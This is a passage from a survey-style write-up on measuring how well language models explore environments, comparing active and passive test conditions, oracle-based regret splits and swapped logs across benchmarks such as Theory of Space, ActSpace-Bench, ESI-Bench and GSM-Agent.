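If the agent had instead turned round at the start, spotted the kettle and narrowed its position to three squares, *E* would have risen to 0.84. A first glimpse of an object raises the score far more than working out exactly where it is. An agent that has narrowed all 12 objects in a standard scene to three squares each gets 0.82, even though it can't be sure of any coordinate. Two explorers can therefore have similar high scores while their logs support quite different numbers of correct answers.

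AC-3 also falls slightly short of ideal because it compares objects only two at a time. Suppose a mug and a bowl are each on one of the same two squares, and a kettle is on one of those or on a third. The mug and the bowl must fill the first two squares, so the kettle is on the third. But AC-3 checks the kettle against the mug and the bowl separately. If the kettle were on the first square, either of them could be on the second, so AC-3 doesn't rule out the first square for the kettle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AC-3 doesn't guarantee overall consistency, but it never rules out an object's true square, so *E* can understate what a log contains but can't overstate it.

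The more serious problem is that a log may contain evidence that a model can't use. STRATEGIST's logs score 1 by design and SCOUT's shorter logs leave more unresolved, but Gemini 3 Pro answered equally well with either. Only GPT-5.2 benefited from the extra information in STRATEGIST's logs.

For the image world, Zhang and colleagues use coverage instead, because pictures are less ambiguous than the text descriptions. An object counts as found once it has been in view, even if the model can't tell which way the object is facing.

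### Making the best use of what was found

When an agent's job is to collect rewards rather than answer questions, an evaluator can score its exploration by how much a perfect player could have earned from what the agent discovered. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025) built mazes and grids of rooms to measure this in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*. The layout, including the positions of balls worth 1 to 10 points each, stays the same across episodes, and the agent keeps its full history. It can collect up to three balls per episode before it runs out of steps. The agent is instructed to explore and gather information about the balls.

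After each episode, a program called an oracle works out the most valuable route using only what is in the agent's history. Regret, the usual measure of performance in such tasks, is the best possible return minus the agent's actual return. The oracle's return splits it in two:

regret = (best possible − oracle) + (oracle − actual)

The first bracket is the exploration gap. The oracle makes no mistakes, so any shortfall from the best possible return must come from something missing in the agent's history. The second bracket, which Grams and colleagues call the exploitation gap, is the return the agent failed to collect from places it had discovered.

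In their worked example, the best possible return is 15. The agent first earns 9, which is also the most the oracle can earn from the agent's history, so the regret of 6 is entirely an exploration gap. In the next episode, the agent tries a new path and earns only 3, but the oracle can now use what the agent found there to earn 12. Regret doubles to 12, made up of an exploration gap of 3 and an exploitation gap of 9. The agent's loss from missing information has therefore halved, even though its return is much lower.

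An agent that reasons perfectly will still have an exploitation gap if it has been told to explore, so the gap shouldn't be read as a measure of bad reasoning. In this episode, the agent gave up 6 of those 9 points by not repeating its earlier route. The other 3 depend on a path that it discovered only during the episode, so it couldn't have planned to collect them.

The exploration gap is easier to interpret and changes the ranking of models. The table gives averages over the grids of rooms for five models from 2024 and a program that moves at random.

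| Explorer | Points collected | Points the oracle could collect | Share of the grid covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.1 | 14.2 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 14.2 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 | 15.0 | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.9 | 16.1 | 67% |
| Mistral Large | 13.9 | 19.2 | 79% |
| o1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 88% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet collected more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Gemini's discoveries were worth more. GPT-4o earned nearly four times as much as the random program but discovered nothing more valuable than the random program did. Grams and colleagues found that only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended with a smaller exploration gap than random movement.

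Coverage is a poor substitute for the value of what an agent finds, because an empty room adds as much to coverage as the room with the best ball. In the table, the random program covered 15 percentage points more of the grid than GPT-4o, but the oracle did no better with the random program's history than with GPT-4o's.

The method requires an oracle, a program that can find the best route through any history. Grams and colleagues call this a strong assumption and say that finding an optimal policy is intractable in many environments. They could do it here because they designed the rooms and nothing in them happens by chance. They also replaced the oracle with a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found that its returns did not reliably measure what the explorers had discovered.

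### Giving the findings to another model

An evaluator who wants to know how much an explorer's findings help a real agent can still use a language model as the fixed reasoner. In *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026), seven models explored three text environments for up to 100 steps without being told what the task would be. The environments were a simulated household, a science laboratory and its surroundings, and a game of gathering materials and crafting objects. Each explorer wrote up what it had learned, and the write-up went into the prompt of the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted the tasks.

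Ye and colleagues also measured coverage, using checkpoints that a program extracts from the environment's internal state. The checkpoints include places to visit, objects to handle and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. An explorer gets credit for a place when it receives the place's description, for an object when the object appears after the explorer has interacted with or examined something, and for an action when it carries the action out. This scoring doesn't need a language model as a judge. The last column gives the change in Qwen3-4B's success rate, in percentage points, compared with attempting the tasks without notes.

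| Explorer | Checkpoints covered | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Good exploration clearly helped, and notes from weak explorers seem to have done some harm. Notes from the five weakest explorers lowered success in all three environments. These 15 decreases are not independent, because all the changes in one environment are measured against the same score without notes. If Qwen3-4B happened to do well in the run without notes, every weak explorer's notes would appear to have made it worse. Most of the decreases are also under two points.

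Among the weak explorers, higher coverage did not go with better results. Qwen3-4B covered more than Qwen2.5-7B, but its notes lowered success by more. Claude's results don't follow coverage closely either. Its coverage was highest in the household environment, at 96.8%, but its notes helped least there, raising success by 6.3 points. In the science environment, it covered 89.3%, and its notes raised success by 11.7 points.

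One likely reason is that coverage counts every checkpoint equally, even though some matter more than others. In a separate example, an explorer that Ye and colleagues trained to seek coverage spent 49 steps in a bedroom. It found the book, the laptop and the mug, and it also discovered that it could carry only one object at a time and could examine an object only while holding it. Those two rules would help with almost any household task, while knowing where the laptop is helps only with tasks that need it.

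The choice of Qwen3-4B limits what the experiment can measure. Without notes, it completed 23.4% of tasks on average, and Claude's notes raised that by 8.6 points to about 32%. It still failed about two-thirds of the tasks, even though Claude had explored nearly everything. A stronger agent might have gained much more from the same notes, or less if it could have worked out most of their contents unaided. The 8.6-point gain therefore measures only how much Claude's notes helped Qwen3-4B, and the ranking of explorers could change if a different model used the notes.

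A second problem is that the notes given to Qwen3-4B contained some of the explorer's own reasoning along with the evidence, because the explorer had to decide what its observations meant and which of them to write down. Claude may have gained part of its advantage by writing better notes. Giving Qwen3-4B the raw logs would remove this difference, but a small model might handle 100 steps of raw text poorly.

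*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) avoids both problems by using a standard algorithm as the reader. In one test, a language model picks a shortlist from 1,682 films for a particular user. The algorithm then recommends films from the shortlist for 1,000 rounds, learning from the user's ratings which ones work best. Ten-film shortlists from the small model Mistral-7B scored about 735 of a possible 1,000 points, compared with 672 for those from Qwen-2.5 and 570 for random ones.

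They tested the use of evidence separately, by giving models a history of choices and payouts and asking for the best next choice. GPT-5-mini always picked the best of five buttons from their past payouts. The models did worse when the best choice also depended on the situation. In a text version with a complicated payout rule, simple linear regression chose correctly about 70% of the time and beat every set-up they tried, including GPT-5.2.

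Harris and Slivkins conclude that language models are useful for exploring large sets of meaningful options but less good at exploiting what they know. However, making a shortlist is a narrow kind of exploration, because the model makes its suggestions without seeing any results and so relies on what it already knows about films. An agent in an unfamiliar flat, by contrast, has to change its plan based on what it finds.

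### Simple searches as a yardstick

Some tasks don't need a separate reasoner, because the score depends only on whether the agent came across the right thing. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) gave models a set of objects that differed in features such as colour and shape. A hidden rule, for example "blue" or "blue and a cube", determined which objects earned a reward. An optimal program always tests the object expected to give the most information, and the step limit was the most steps this program could need. Sawyer and colleagues counted how often each model found a rewarding object within that limit, and didn't require the model to state the rule.

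Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both Gemini 2.5 models did almost exactly as well as the optimal program when the rule used one feature. Most models did much worse when the rule combined two features. GPT-4o was no better than random choice once there were more than seven colours, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to optimal.

In a small 3D version, Sawyer and colleagues scored the two stages separately. They counted the steps until the model had seen enough to identify the rule, then checked whether it named the rule correctly. The model gathered information efficiently, but visual errors affected its answers.

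*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker exploration in tasks that contain traps. In the simplest task, a model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by asking for its height at one position at a time. The curve has seven modest peaks and a narrow one at least four times as high. The score is the greatest height the model has found, as a share of the curve's maximum, whether or not the model recognises it as the best. In the other tasks, the model searches a tree with branches that look good at first but lead to poor results, or looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies as many hidden conditions as possible.

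JafariRaviz and colleagues compared ten model set-ups with programs a few lines long. On the curve task, the program spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range, then uses the rest near the best point so far. With 48 queries, it averaged 0.97, while GPT-5 averaged 0.72 and the best model, GPT-5-mini, averaged 0.77. In the main comparison, the simple programs beat every model on all three tasks and at every query budget. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the people who wrote the programs knew that the tasks contained traps and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Still, the rule of searching the whole range before focusing on one part is easy to think of, and the models often spent most of their queries near an early peak.

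More queries helped the models much less than they helped the programs. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs often worked better. GPT-5-nano with medium reasoning scored 0.48 on the curve in one run of 48 queries, and 0.96 when JafariRaviz and colleagues took the best result from four runs of 12. A single well-planned run could do at least as well by requesting the same 48 heights, but a fresh run isn't drawn back to a peak that an earlier one found.

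Regular summaries of the history also helped. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on the curve when a summary replaced its earlier history every eight queries. The summaries listed the known heights in order and the gaps between them. This made the old evidence easier to use without adding any new evidence, and the model then chose better places to look.

This result points to a limit of every method described so far. An evaluator can have a different reasoner read the finished log, but the model's own reasoning has already influenced which observations are in it. For example, a model that forgets which rooms it has searched will search some of them twice. A low information score then shows that the log is poor, but not whether the model is bad at planning or lost track of what it had seen.

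### Tests that can't prove the guess wrong

Beliefs can distort exploration through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured it with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up" and tested sets such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so every such test got a yes and none exposed the wrong guess, as testing 1, 2, 3 would have.

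Jhaveri and colleagues used a range of rules and had models alternate between guessing the rule and testing a set, for up to 45 turns. They divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. A low ratio indicates confirmation bias. All eleven model set-ups had ratios below one, and those with higher ratios tended to discover more rules.

Jhaveri and colleagues then told the models to think in opposites, for example by changing one property of the last set they had tested. Another prompt told them to look for two complementary rules at once. The researchers report that such prompts raised the average discovery rate from 42% to 56%, but their table shows that these averages cover only the six set-ups that reasoned at length before answering. In the other five, thinking in opposites raised the average from about 19% to 25%, but looking for two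 rules lowered it to 13%.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of how good the evidence is. Qwen3-14B without extended reasoning had a ratio of 0.72 and discovered 23% of the rules, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.66 and discovered 73%. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B's ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, but its discovery rate rose from 33% to 41%.

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a test that fits the guess can also prove it wrong. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "increasing even numbers", the set 1, 2, 3 fits the guess, but the answer is "no", which refutes it. They kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad, which makes this case less common.

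An ideal reasoner would score the same test by how much information the answer provides, whatever rule the model had guessed. Suppose eight rules are equally likely. If four of them allow the proposed set, either answer eliminates four rules and provides one bit of information. If none of them allows it, the answer is certain to be no and provides no information, even though the set violates whichever of the eight rules the model had guessed.

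## How can the gap be divided between the two stages?

An active-passive gap compares two explorers, the model itself and a script, while the same model does the reasoning. If that model also reads a log from a third explorer, the gap splits into two parts. Write *S*(*x*) for the model's score when explorer *x* collected the observations:

*S*(script) − *S*(self) = [*S*(script) − *S*(third)] + [*S*(third) − *S*(self)]

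The equation holds for any third explorer, so what the parts mean depends on which one the evaluator chooses. A random walk shows how much of a score requires no skill at exploring. A simpler script shows how much of the gap depends on how thorough the original script is. With either choice, differences in how the logs are presented can affect both the total gap and its parts.

### A random walk and an ideal route

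Liu and colleagues used a random walk in ActSpace-Bench, their benchmark from *Seeking in Space*. It has 994 questions in 234 exploration episodes, set in 72 real interiors that other researchers had scanned and photographed from many positions. The model moves between those positions in steps of roughly 30 centimetres or turns of roughly 45 degrees. After each move, it gets the photograph taken there and its exact position relative to the start.

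Each episode has three to five questions, such as how far the cabinet is from the shelf, or where the fireplace is relative to the starting position. Unlike in Theory of Space, the model knows the questions before it starts exploring. It has 40 steps and can stop early. As it explores, it can see only the starting photograph and the eight most recent ones, but it keeps a written record of all its moves.

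The same model also answers the questions from two other logs. One records a random walk of 40 steps. The other records an ideal route, which a program computes from the scans as the shortest one that brings all the necessary objects into view. The model gets each of these logs in one message, with all the photographs visible.

Liu and colleagues tested 23 models. The table gives percentage scores for nine of them. It includes a version of the random walk that shows only the starting photograph and the last eight views. In the condition without photographs, the models had to answer every question, but only answerable questions counted toward the score.

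| Model | No photographs | Random walk, all views | Random walk, last eight | Own exploration | Ideal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 74.0 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.1 | 61.8 | 43.2 | 68.7 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38.6 | 59.2 | 46.8 | 61.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44.2 | 61.4 | 37.8 | 55.1 | 86.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 39.0 | 55.6 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 75.3 |
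| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.9 | 44.9 | not reported | 40.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.9 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.1 | 56.9 | not reported | 31.2 | 73.4 |
| SenseNova-SI-1.1-2B | 35.9 | 31.1 | not reported | 31.2 | 31.9 |

Comparing scores with a random walk separates Terra from Haiku, even though both lose a similar amount when exploring instead of following the ideal route (31.8 points for Terra and 30.1 for Haiku). Terra beats the eight-view random walk by 17.3 points, while Haiku beats it by only 2.0, so Terra's choices are much better than chance and Haiku's are barely better.

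The result depends heavily on which random walk the evaluator uses. A reader that sees every view from the walk beats Terra by 6.3 points, but this comparison is unfair to Terra, which could see at most nine photographs when it answered. The eight-view version probably favors the exploring models, because they have seen every photograph along their route and can write short notes, while the reader of the shortened walk apparently never gets the earlier views. Opus clearly benefits from what it saw earlier, since it scores 83% on questions whose evidence has dropped out of view, compared with 87% when the evidence is still visible. A fair estimate of Opus's gain over a random walk therefore probably lies between 3.9 points, the result against the full walk, and 12.3 points, the result against the eight-view version.

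Liu and colleagues also compared the explorers without a reasoner, by counting how often each model saw all the evidence and how often a random walk of the same length did. All the proprietary models except Luna found all the evidence more often than the walk, by up to 33.5 percentage points. Of the other 17 models, 12 did significantly worse than the walk, because they went back and forth between a few views or turned on the spot. The walk is a stronger baseline than one might expect, since 40 random steps find all the evidence in 56% of episodes.

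SenseNova-SI-1.1-2B, a small model trained for spatial tasks, has a gap of only 0.7 points. It mostly answers from the starting view and scores higher with no photographs than on the ideal route, so the small gap is not a result of good exploration.

### Memory and abstention

Forgetting also contributes to the gap to the ideal route. Terra usually walks until its steps run out, and it loses most of its points on questions whose evidence it has seen but can no longer see. It scores 26% on these, compared with 78% when the evidence is visible. It declines to answer 71% of these questions and scores 89% on the rest, so it rarely misremembers. When Liu and colleagues asked Terra where the objects were, it gave a position for 91% of those still visible but only 15% of those it had seen earlier.

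Forgetting should count as a reasoning failure, since an explorer that found the lamp has done its job. But an agent reading the ideal route never has to remember anything, so subtracting Terra's active score from its ideal-route score counts forgetting as an exploration failure. Showing the ideal route through the same eight-view window would correct this. Liu and colleagues did so for the random walk but report no such run for the ideal route.

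They also made 64 questions unanswerable by removing every photograph that showed one of the objects involved. The correct response to these questions is that the answer can't be determined. The main results include 63 of them. When exploring, Terra declined to answer 84% of them, Haiku 50%, Luna 44%, Sol 33%, Sonnet 16% and Opus none. In 37% of its episodes, Opus noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. Answering anyway is a good strategy under the scoring rules, because declining an answerable question earns nothing and only about one question in 15 is unanswerable.

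How readily a model guesses therefore affects its gap. Terra declined to answer 39% of the answerable questions. If it had guessed on those questions and got 28% of them right, the rate expected by chance, it would have scored about 60 instead of 55.1. So roughly five points of its 31.8-point gap may come from declining to guess.

The ideal route has two other weaknesses as a reference. First, the program that plans it has every object's location and ends the route as soon as the last necessary object comes into view, so the final photograph could serve as a hint. The prompt limits this risk by describing the photographs only as taken along a path. Second, in seven episodes the ideal route is longer than the 40 steps the model gets. Liu and colleagues left these episodes out of the main results, since no explorer could have found all the evidence.

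### A similar design with human scores

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ESI-Bench*, had already compared exploration with both a random tour and a prepared route. (Liu and colleagues list ESI-Bench as having no ideal route, but the prepared routes serve that purpose.) Its 3,081 tasks take place in a simulator where the agent can also handle objects, for example by tipping out a glass to see whether there is a chestnut inside. People did the tasks under the same conditions, so ESI-Bench provides the human active-passive gap that Theory of Space lacks. These are scores in per cent on three of its 29 kinds of task:

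| Task | Reasoner | Random tour | Own exploration | Prepared route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether objects touch | GPT-5 | 41.7 | 64.2 | 90.0 |
| | People | 40.8 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
| What a rigid container holds | GPT-5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 95.0 |
| | People | 42.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Geometric arrangement of objects | GPT-5 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| | People | 33.5 | 74.3 | 86.3 |

When asked whether objects touch, GPT-5 and people do almost equally well with the prepared route, but people score 24 points higher when both have to explore. This is strong evidence that GPT-5's problem on this question is exploration. On geometric arrangement, such as whether three objects form an equilateral triangle, GPT-5 has no gap because it does badly even with the right views.

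GPT-5 usually beats the random tour in ESI-Bench, while most models in ActSpace-Bench do worse than the random walk. The two results aren't directly comparable. The random tour in ESI-Bench doesn't seem to include handling objects, so a model that explores for itself may do better simply because it can pick things up.

### Splitting the gap in Theory of Space

In the text world of Theory of Space, the simpler script, SCOUT, can serve as the third explorer. Zhang and colleagues report enough scores to split the gap for two models:

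- For GPT-5.2, 90.4 − 72.0 = (90.4 − 83.9) + (83.9 − 72.0), or 18.4 = 6.5 + 11.9.
- For Gemini 3 Pro, 86.5 − 81.5 = (86.5 − 86.7) + (86.7 − 81.5), or 5.0 = −0.2 + 5.2.

In each sum, the first part is the benefit of STRATEGIST's richer log, and the second is what remains with SCOUT's.

SCOUT took fewer steps than either model, so the remaining points are unlikely to come from a larger number of observations. It may have chosen better views, its log may have been easier to read, or exploring may itself have made the models' answers worse. The three scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

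### A grid of explorers and reasoners

Separating them takes more combinations of explorer and reasoner. An evaluator can set these out in a grid:

| Who explored | The tested model reads | Another model reads | An ideal reasoner reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model | Active test, or self-replay | Swapped log | Evidence in the model's log |
| Another model | Swapped log | That model's active test, or self-replay | Evidence in the other model's log |
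| Random walk | Random-walk score | The other model's random-walk score | Evidence found by chance |
| Script | Passive test | The other model's passive test | Evidence in the script's log |

Each column uses one reasoner and each row uses one log, so differences within a column come from the logs and differences within a row come from the reasoners.

The active test and self-replay share the top left cell because they use the same evidence. With self-replay as the third explorer's log, the equation becomes

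passive − active = (passive − self-replay) + (self-replay − active)

The first bracket measures how much more useful the script's log is to this model than the model's own log. The second measures how having just explored affects its answers, for example by filling its context with old plans and mistakes. If GPT-5.2 scored 75 (an invented figure) when it reread its own text logs, then 3.0 of the 11.9 points left after the switch to SCOUT would come from having explored, and 8.9 from the difference between the two logs. A score below 72 would mean that exploring had helped it answer, perhaps because it had made useful notes. The replayed log must have the same format as the script's, or the effect of the format will be counted in the wrong bracket.

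Swapping logs shows whether one model explores better than another. If models A and B both score higher with A's logs, A's evidence is more useful to both. If each does better with its own, they may differ in what kind of evidence they can use, and neither is simply the better explorer.

Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues report neither a self-replay nor a swapped log. Other experiments have covered parts of the grid. In MNIST-PRO, the benchmark of hidden digits, Toh and colleagues had models read glimpses from their own and each other's explorations, but first pasted the glimpses into a single picture, which also changed the presentation. In the causal-learning experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues, several models, including GPT-4o itself, read GPT-4o's logs. Samiei and colleagues gave one person's tests to another person, but their language models only explored.

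In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped histories between models partway through a series of linked tasks, such as buying products that have to go together. The second model continued from the first model's history instead of its own. A history from a stronger model generally improved its results on the remaining tasks, and a history from a weaker one made them worse. This held even when the two histories contained the same successes and failures.

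One reason may be that models copied how their predecessors worked. The small model Qwen3.5-4B normally typed short search queries. In one shopping task, it wrote more detailed queries after inheriting a history from the larger Qwen3.5-27B, and bought the right item. With its own history, it bought the wrong item, although both histories recorded the same correct purchases.

A swapped log can pass on the explorer's habits as well as its evidence. Removing the explorer's reasoning from the log reduces this copying but can also remove useful information. When Choi and colleagues removed Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning from the log, Qwen3.5-4B's average score fell from 28.6 to 12.5. The models in this experiment kept acting after the swap, so copied search habits had more chance to affect their results than in a test where the model only reads and answers.

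Using only histories with matching outcomes, Choi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between how much stronger the first model was than the second and how much the second model's score changed. That figure may be too high because they subtracted the second model's usual score from both quantities, so any chance error in that score moves both in the same direction.

### Why the order of replacement matters

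Even with a complete grid, there isn't always a single way to divide the gap between the two stages. Suppose a test has 100 questions. The model finds the evidence for 50 of them when it explores on its own, and a script finds it for all 100. When given the evidence, the model answers correctly 60% of the time and an ideal reasoner always answers correctly. Neither guesses when the evidence is missing.

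| Invented scores | The model reads | An ideal reasoner reads |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own log | 30 | 50 |
| The script's log | 60 | 100 |

The model gets 70 questions wrong. If the evaluator first replaces the explorer with an ideal one, the score rises from 30 to 60, and then to 100 when the reasoner is replaced too. Exploration seems to account for 30 of the lost points and reasoning for 40. If the evaluator replaces the reasoner first, the score rises from 30 to 50 and then to 100, so reasoning seems to account for 20 points and exploration for 50.

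The difference comes from 20 questions for which the model lacked the evidence and would have answered wrongly even with it, so fixing either stage alone would not have helped. Statisticians call this an interaction. Averaging the two orders gives 40 points for exploration and 30 for reasoning, but that is only a convention for dividing the 20 questions between the stages. Reporting all four scores is more informative.

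An active-passive comparison always replaces the explorer and keeps the model's own reasoning, so the gap here is 30 points, which is how much this model would gain from better exploration now. A program that checks what the model's log contains would instead give 50 points, which is how much the model would gain from better exploration if its reasoning were already perfect.

Real results show the same problem. The ideal route hardly improves the scores of the weakest models in ActSpace-Bench, even though the largest share of their lost points is on questions whose evidence they never found, which suggests that they mainly need to explore better. In Theory of Space, too, the value of a richer log depends on which model reads it, since only GPT-5.2 gained from STRATEGIST's.

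### How certain are the parts?

A difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone unless the two share some of their errors. Evaluators can take advantage of this by using the same scenes in both protocols and subtracting scene by scene. Some flats are hard for everybody, and subtracting within each flat removes much of that variation. If σ is the spread of scores across *n* scenes, the same in both protocols, and ρ is the correlation between a scene's active and passive scores, the standard error of the gap is

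√(2σ²(1 − ρ) / *n*)

Suppose σ is 15 points, ρ is 0.6 and there are 100 scenes. The standard error is then 1.3 points, or 2.1 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing and treats ρ as zero. Gemini's 3.2-point gap in the image world would be about 2.4 standard errors with pairing and 1.5 without. I invented σ and ρ because Zhang and colleagues report only averages. They could calculate the real standard error from the scores for each scene.

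A model's route also varies from run to run. Zhang and colleagues ran the proprietary models at a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in their output. If GPT-5.2 misses an object in one run, the mistake can affect many of the 27 questions about that scene. Testing more scenes or exploring each scene several times averages out these chance misses, but asking more questions about the same exploration doesn't. If the model also answers from each log several times, an evaluator can tell whether its scores vary because of its routes or its answers.

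Liu and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole scenes, to account for the dependence between questions about the same scene. But they ran every model except Haiku only once. Over three runs, Haiku's active score varied by about 2.5 points around its average. If other models vary as much, Sonnet's lead of 2.0 points over the full random walk could easily be chance, and Opus's lead of 3.9 points might be too. Variation of this size is much too small to explain the leads of 12 to 26 points that the four strongest models have over the eight-view walk.

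Dividing a gap makes each part less certain, relative to its size, than the whole. An error in GPT-5.2's score with SCOUT's log would also shift points from one part to the other, because both are calculated from that score. If the true score were 82.9 instead of 83.9, the richer script would account for 7.5 points instead of 6.5, and the remainder would be 10.9 instead of 11.9.

Comparing parts between models adds still more uncertainty, because it involves four scores. STRATEGIST's richer log helped GPT-5.2 by 6.7 points more than it helped Gemini. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.3 points. Even if the shared scenes double the standard error, the difference is about two and a half standard errors, so the two models probably differ in how much they gain from the extra evidence.

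## Does the same gap appear when agents search documents or ask questions?

Models also lose points when they have to gather evidence by searching documents or asking questions, often more than they lose in Theory of Space. These gaps are hard to compare because the passive condition doesn't always contain exactly the evidence the active model could have reached. If it contains more, even a perfect explorer will have a gap.

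### Arithmetic with the facts hidden

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turns GSM8K, a well-known collection of school arithmetic problems, into a search task. Suppose a problem asks how many books are on a shelf with 20 on top and 40 at the bottom. The agent sees only the question, and each number is in a separate document. The database has 32,315 documents for 7,323 problems, about four per problem. A search returns the five closest matches, and the agent can page through up to 100. To stop agents from simply searching for the main character's name, Zhu and colleagues removed it from the text of 30% of the documents.

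Each model was tested on 100 problems. The last column gives a lower bound on the percentage of problems that the model answered correctly without finding every document.

| Model | Correct | Found every document | Searches and page turns | Correct without every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 53% | 13.3 | at least 15.5 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 52% | 10.0 | at least 14.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.0% | 42% | 7.4 | at least 14.0 |
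| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 25% | 2.9 | at least 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 22% | 1.9 | at least 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 8% | 0.9 | at least 11.4 |

GPT-5 found all the documents in 52% of tasks. Even if it answered every one of those correctly, another 14.8 percentage points of its accuracy must have come from tasks where it missed at least one document. Those tasks account for more than a fifth of its correct answers, and for DeepSeek-V3 the share is more than half. Dividing GPT-5's accuracy by 52% is therefore not a valid estimate of how well it reasons from complete evidence, because the result would be 128%.

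An agent can answer correctly without finding every document, because some documents may not be needed, a missing number may be easy to guess, or the model may have memorized the problem, since GSM8K has been public since 2021. Accuracy here therefore doesn't measure how well the agent reasons from complete evidence. To measure that, an evaluator needs to score the tasks where the agent found everything separately from the tasks where it didn't.

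Al Bateh and Saab (2026) report this kind of split in *MIRA-Math*. They withhold one fact from each maths problem, and the model has to ask another model for it. GPT-5.1 never obtained the fact in 20.0% of problems, obtained it but answered wrongly in 11.1%, and answered correctly in 68.9%. These shares add up to 100%, so GPT-5.1 was almost never right without the fact. A correct answer without it is unlikely because a program generates each problem so that more than one answer is possible until the fact is known. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini failed to obtain the fact about as often (21.3%), but obtained it and still answered wrongly in 54.0% of problems.

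### What filtering does to the gap

GSM-Agent's passive condition puts the question and all its documents in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues report that when the models have to search instead, GPT-5 scores about 33 points lower and DeepSeek-V3 up to 80 points lower. Adding these losses to the active scores gives passive scores of almost exactly 100% for both models.

That is largely because of how they chose the problems. Language models had written the documents, and some documents might have lacked a necessary fact, so Zhu and colleagues kept only the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved when given all the documents. This is a sensible way to remove broken problems, but it also removes sound ones that are hard to reason about. The filter therefore ensures a passive score near the maximum, at least for models as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap adds little information to the active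 score.

Filtering can also widen a gap. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems when it is given the documents, and its own searches find the documents for half of the easy problems and half of the hard ones. It scores 80% on the passive test and 40% on the active one, a gap of 40 points. If the evaluator drops the 20 problems that the model can't solve even with the documents, the scores become 100% and 50%, and the gap grows to 50 points with no change in the model.

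The passive prompt also leaves out the irrelevant documents. GPT-5 made about ten tool calls per task, each returning five documents, so it may have looked through as many as 50 documents to find about four relevant ones. Some of its 33-point gap may come from sorting through irrelevant documents rather than from searching badly. Adding the same irrelevant documents to the passive prompt would show how much of the gap they account for.

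### Going back to earlier searches

To find out why some models did so much better, Zhu and colleagues grouped the documents into 250 clusters by similarity and assigned each search to the nearest cluster. A search could enter a new cluster, stay in the same one, or return to one the agent had left. Models that returned more often were generally more accurate. The share of searches in new clusters was only weakly related to accuracy, and staying in the same cluster was associated with lower accuracy.

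An agent needs at least three searches to leave a cluster and return, and several of the weaker models averaged two or fewer. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how many searches a model makes. But the number of searches alone doesn't explain the results. When Zhu and colleagues told three weaker models to continue whenever they tried to stop, the models' accuracy rose only slightly.

The researchers then gave four models a "revisit" tool, which worked like the ordinary search tool but came with an instruction to use it for returning to earlier queries. They also tried tools for exploring and for thinking. These tools improved accuracy more than a prompt to think step by step with two of the models, and about as much with the other two. Across all these strategies, accuracy rose most where revisiting increased most. This is some evidence that revisiting helps, but the strategies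 may also have made the models search more carefully in other ways.

Zhu and colleagues ran the models with ReAct, a common method in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting. This may have made some models stop early. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) found that, in visual tasks with unreliable evidence, ReAct agents consistently stopped sooner than agents prompted to keep track of their uncertainty.

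### Puzzles and guessing games

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, tested how well models ask questions, using the AR-Bench benchmark. In one task, the model interrogates five suspects to find a murderer. In another, it asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story. In the third, it tries to guess a four-digit number and learns after each guess how many digits are correct and how many of those are in the right place. A good strategy always finds the number within seven guesses, but GPT-4o was allowed 25 and found it 35% of the time.

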